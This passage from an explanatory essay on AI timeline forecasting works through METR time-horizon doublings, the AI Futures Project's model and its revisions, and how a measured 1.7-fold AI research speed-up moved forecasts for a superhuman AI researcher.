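On either assumption, the date is when a model would complete half of such tasks, and the forecast covers only software tasks with a checkable result. Wiblin explains that half is less impressive than it sounds. By METR's rule of thumb, a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest, so repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

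Wiblin also points out that METR times people who have never seen the code. A company would be replacing someone who works on it every day, and that person might need as little as a tenth of the time for some tasks.

If a model's horizon at 80% success is a fifth of its horizon at 50%, requiring 80% success adds 2.3 doublings. If experienced employees are ten times as fast, that adds another 3.3.

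| Target | Doublings from today | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month, half the time | 2.6 | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| A working year, half the time | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| A working year, 80% of the time | 8.5 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| An experienced employee's working year, 80% of the time | 11.9 | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |

The last row is closer to what most people mean by replacing a programmer, and its date is about two to three years later than the headline figure. It still covers only programming. Wiblin notes that people at AI companies spend a shrinking share of their time programming, as AI does more of it, and that automation of the rest of their work could lag by many years.

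### Doublings that get shorter

The doubling time need not stay constant. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, models reach a time horizon of one working year in about 17 months instead of 22. At that pace, infinitely many doublings take a total of 3.6 / (1 − 0.9), or 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after three years.

A person who can run a two-year project can probably run a four-year one, because both need much the same skills. Once an AI has those skills, the length of a task may hardly matter. Ryan Greenblatt accepted this argument in an August 2025 post for Redwood Research, but doubted that the effect would matter soon. He thought people's general skills come into play on tasks of a few months, and that for AI this would happen only on longer tasks. He gave a 10–15% chance that the effect would double the pace before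 AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. He thought Kokotajlo's figure was about 35%.

Past data don't help much in choosing between the curves, because a trend that became steeper once can look very like one that keeps getting steeper. Epoch AI tested straight lines against hyperbolic curves, which rise to infinity at a definite date, but the acceleration it found seems to have come from reasoning models.

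### The AI Futures Project's model

Kokotajlo and his colleagues try to calculate the pace instead of assuming it. Their *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, December 2025) simulates an AI company whose models gradually take over its research. The first milestone is an automated coder, AI good enough that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The second is a superhuman AI researcher. The third, top-expert-dominating AI, is better than the top human experts at virtually every task, and the last, superintelligence, is *much* better than the best of them.

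The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines hardware with better methods. A forecaster has to choose how much effective compute an automated coder needs. At first the group estimated this amount from METR's data, by deciding how long a time horizon such a coder must have and how much more effective compute each doubling of that horizon takes.

Four things then determine how fast the company's software improves. Coding ability determines how quickly researchers can turn an idea into an experiment, and computing power determines how many experiments they can run. Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much they learn from each. The fourth is the return to research, which falls as the easy ideas run out.

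Automation completes the feedback loop that Davidson describes, because better software makes the AI a better programmer and a better judge of experiments. Early on, most of the help comes from coding, but those gains are limited because a company with unlimited programmers still has a limited number of chips. After that, taste in choosing experiments matters more, since choosing twice as well is worth as much as running twice as many experiments of the old quality. Progress keeps accelerating only if the AI's taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

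The model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI as one more piece of AI research. Anyone who takes seriously the data bottleneck that Tadepalli describes should add data-collection time to the model's forecast.

### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described only the year the group thought most likely for AGI, and most of the probability can still fall after the most likely year. In 2025 the group moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier.

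| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027, according to all the forecasters |

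The milestones differ from row to row, so the dates do not form a single series. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, and that the other writers' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of substantial errors in several news articles about the change. One reason for confusion is that a model's output is not the same as a forecaster's opinion. When titotal criticized the original model, the group replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely.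 The group also uses other evidence, and thinks a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

Much of the three to five years came from the assumption that AI would speed up research less *before* it fully automated coding. METR's findings at Anthropic contradict this assumption more directly than they contradict any other part of the model.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo measured AI progress at 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace held, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they put the pace at 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. Leaving aside any help from AI, they expected slower growth in computing and hiring to delay these dates.

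The April 2026 revision came largely from changing how fast horizons double and what horizon an automated coder needs. Neither has to change drastically to move the date by more than a year. Suppose the horizon is now 12 hours. A forecaster who requires 6,000 hours and assumes the horizon doubles every five months will wait 45 months, while one who requires 2,000 hours and assumes it doubles every four months will wait 30.

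In August the AI Futures Project added new ways to estimate when coding would be automated, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI helps programmers. Its forecast dates became only slightly earlier. Less than three months later, the dates changed much more.

### How a 1.7-fold speed-up moved the date

Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. The speed-up was also five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, gives the benchmark trend behind METR's estimate. Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year on the company's index, but have gained about 29 a year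 since October 2025.

Faster progress brings the forecast date forward even if it never accelerates again, because the remaining work takes less time. When Lifland and colleagues extended the recent trend in research taste in a straight line, they got July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty about the inputs.

The speed-up is also evidence about the strength of the feedback. The forecasters ran the full model many times and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They then also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May 2026. This made the median date later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of the futures that met the first condition.

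| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

These five methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because the straight line for taste is a simplified version of the full model and most of the data come from one company. The starting point also matters a lot. The benchmark method, for example, gives December 2027 if staff reports of AI's past help are accurate. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the whole speed-up happened in twelve months, so the curve is steeper and the date moves up to July.

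The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. Suppose the chance of a true speed-up of at least 1.7 is 4%, as in the August model, and that an assessment like METR's would report such a speed-up 60% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. After such a report, the chance is still only 20%. If the chance beforehand should have been 20% instead of 4%, it rises to 60%. So a forecaster who accepts the 1.7 probably already thought the August model was wrong, yet the February date comes from the few runs of that model that fit the 1.7. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion.

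They may also have given AI too much credit. Tadepalli published an explanation of METR's assessment that largely confirmed it, but later had doubts. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for *training*, but Tadepalli thinks more computing power for *experiments* is a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, the faster pace will last only as long as Anthropic can keep adding chips at the new rate, and there is less reason to expect it to cause further acceleration.

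Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

### Greenblatt's later date

Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast moved the other way, towards the slow-then-fast view. At the start of that year, he had given a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. After GPT-5 came out, he lowered these to 15% and 45%. These forecasts imply that his chance of it happening in a given year, if it had not happened already, fell from about 7% to under 5% for each year before 2029, but rose slightly, from 9.6% to 10.3%, for each of the next four years.

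Progress in 2025 had been faster than usual, with horizons doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But Greenblatt had thought that much larger reinforcement learning runs might give AI an eight-hour horizon by then, and this hadn't happened. A reader asked whether he was making too much of a single model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than impressive.

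He expected horizons to double every 170 days and reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. That implies a horizon of about 15 hours in November 2026. The measured horizon is 27 hours, although METR's tasks have changed since. He also calculated that horizons would have to double every 96 days for AI to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and gave that a 25% chance. At METR's latest rate, they double about every 110 days.

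So he was too pessimistic about the trend, but the trend was only part of his forecast. Even with help from AI, he expected it to take about two years to get from month-long benchmark tasks to the full automation of research engineering, then another three to 18 months before AI could do the rest of AI research. If the 80% horizon is now a fifth of 27 hours, models will reach month-long tasks in the spring of 2028. Adding his delays puts the full automation of AI research between the summer of 2030 and late 2031. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher three or four years sooner. Most of that difference is about what happens after models can do month-long benchmark tasks, and extrapolating time horizons can't resolve it.

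People revise their forecasts by comparing results with what they expected, so the same result can move two people's forecasts in opposite directions. Wiblin had expected horizons to keep doubling every four months, so he didn't change his timeline when they did. He shortened it by about a year because of other news, including AI companies' revenue and the arrival of useful agents. In January 2026, fully automated AI research in 2027 would have shocked him. By July he could imagine it, and he thought 2028 was plausible.

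The crowd on Metaculus has made a far larger revision. According to 80,000 Hours, its median forecast in 2020 was that AGI was about fifty years away, but by December 2024 the median was 2031, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. If the 2020 forecast had been right, about 46 years would have remained in 2024, but forecasters then expected only six or seven. Either AI was approaching the milestone about seven times as fast as they had assumed, or they had greatly overestimated how far away it was. We can't tell which from the median alone. The question also requires some robotics, so a forecaster could have changed their mind about robots instead of language models.

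### Why a small speed-up matters so much

Forecasts with a slow start and a fast finish are unusually sensitive to early evidence. Suppose a milestone needs ten more years of progress at the old pace. AI already adds to that pace, and the addition may stay constant, double every year or double every six months. With a 1.7-fold speed-up, for example, the addition is 0.7 times the old pace, and if it doubles every year, it will be 1.4 times the old pace a year later.

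| Speed-up today | Addition stays the same | Doubles every year | Doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 9.1 years | 5.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.3-fold | 7.7 years | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 1.7-fold | 5.9 years | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |

Someone who estimates today's speed-up at 1.1-fold, and expects the amount above 1 to double every year, will expect a 1.7-fold speed-up in 2.8 years. If the speed-up is already 1.7-fold, the acceleration began 2.8 years earlier than they thought. The milestone then comes 2.1 years sooner, as does nearly everything after it, even though the difference between the two speed-ups would be easy to miss in a year's benchmark scores.

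When progress accelerates, the difficulty of the milestone affects the wait less than one might expect. If the milestone needed twenty years of ordinary progress instead of ten, the wait in the middle of the bottom row would rise only from three years to about four. With a constant 1.7-fold speed-up, it would double to almost twelve. This is why people who expect an intelligence explosion worry much less about which abilities AI still lacks than do people who think limits on chips or data will stop the acceleration.

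METR's assessment mostly helps us choose a row of the table, but the choice of column matters at least as much. Lifland and colleagues' figures for May and November, 1.2 and 1.7, would mean that the addition is doubling every 3.3 months, faster than anything in the table. If the true figures were 1.3 and 1.5, the doubling time would be about eight months. Both pairs are well within the uncertainty of the estimates, and a third measurement in 2027 would narrow the range far more than further debate about the first two.
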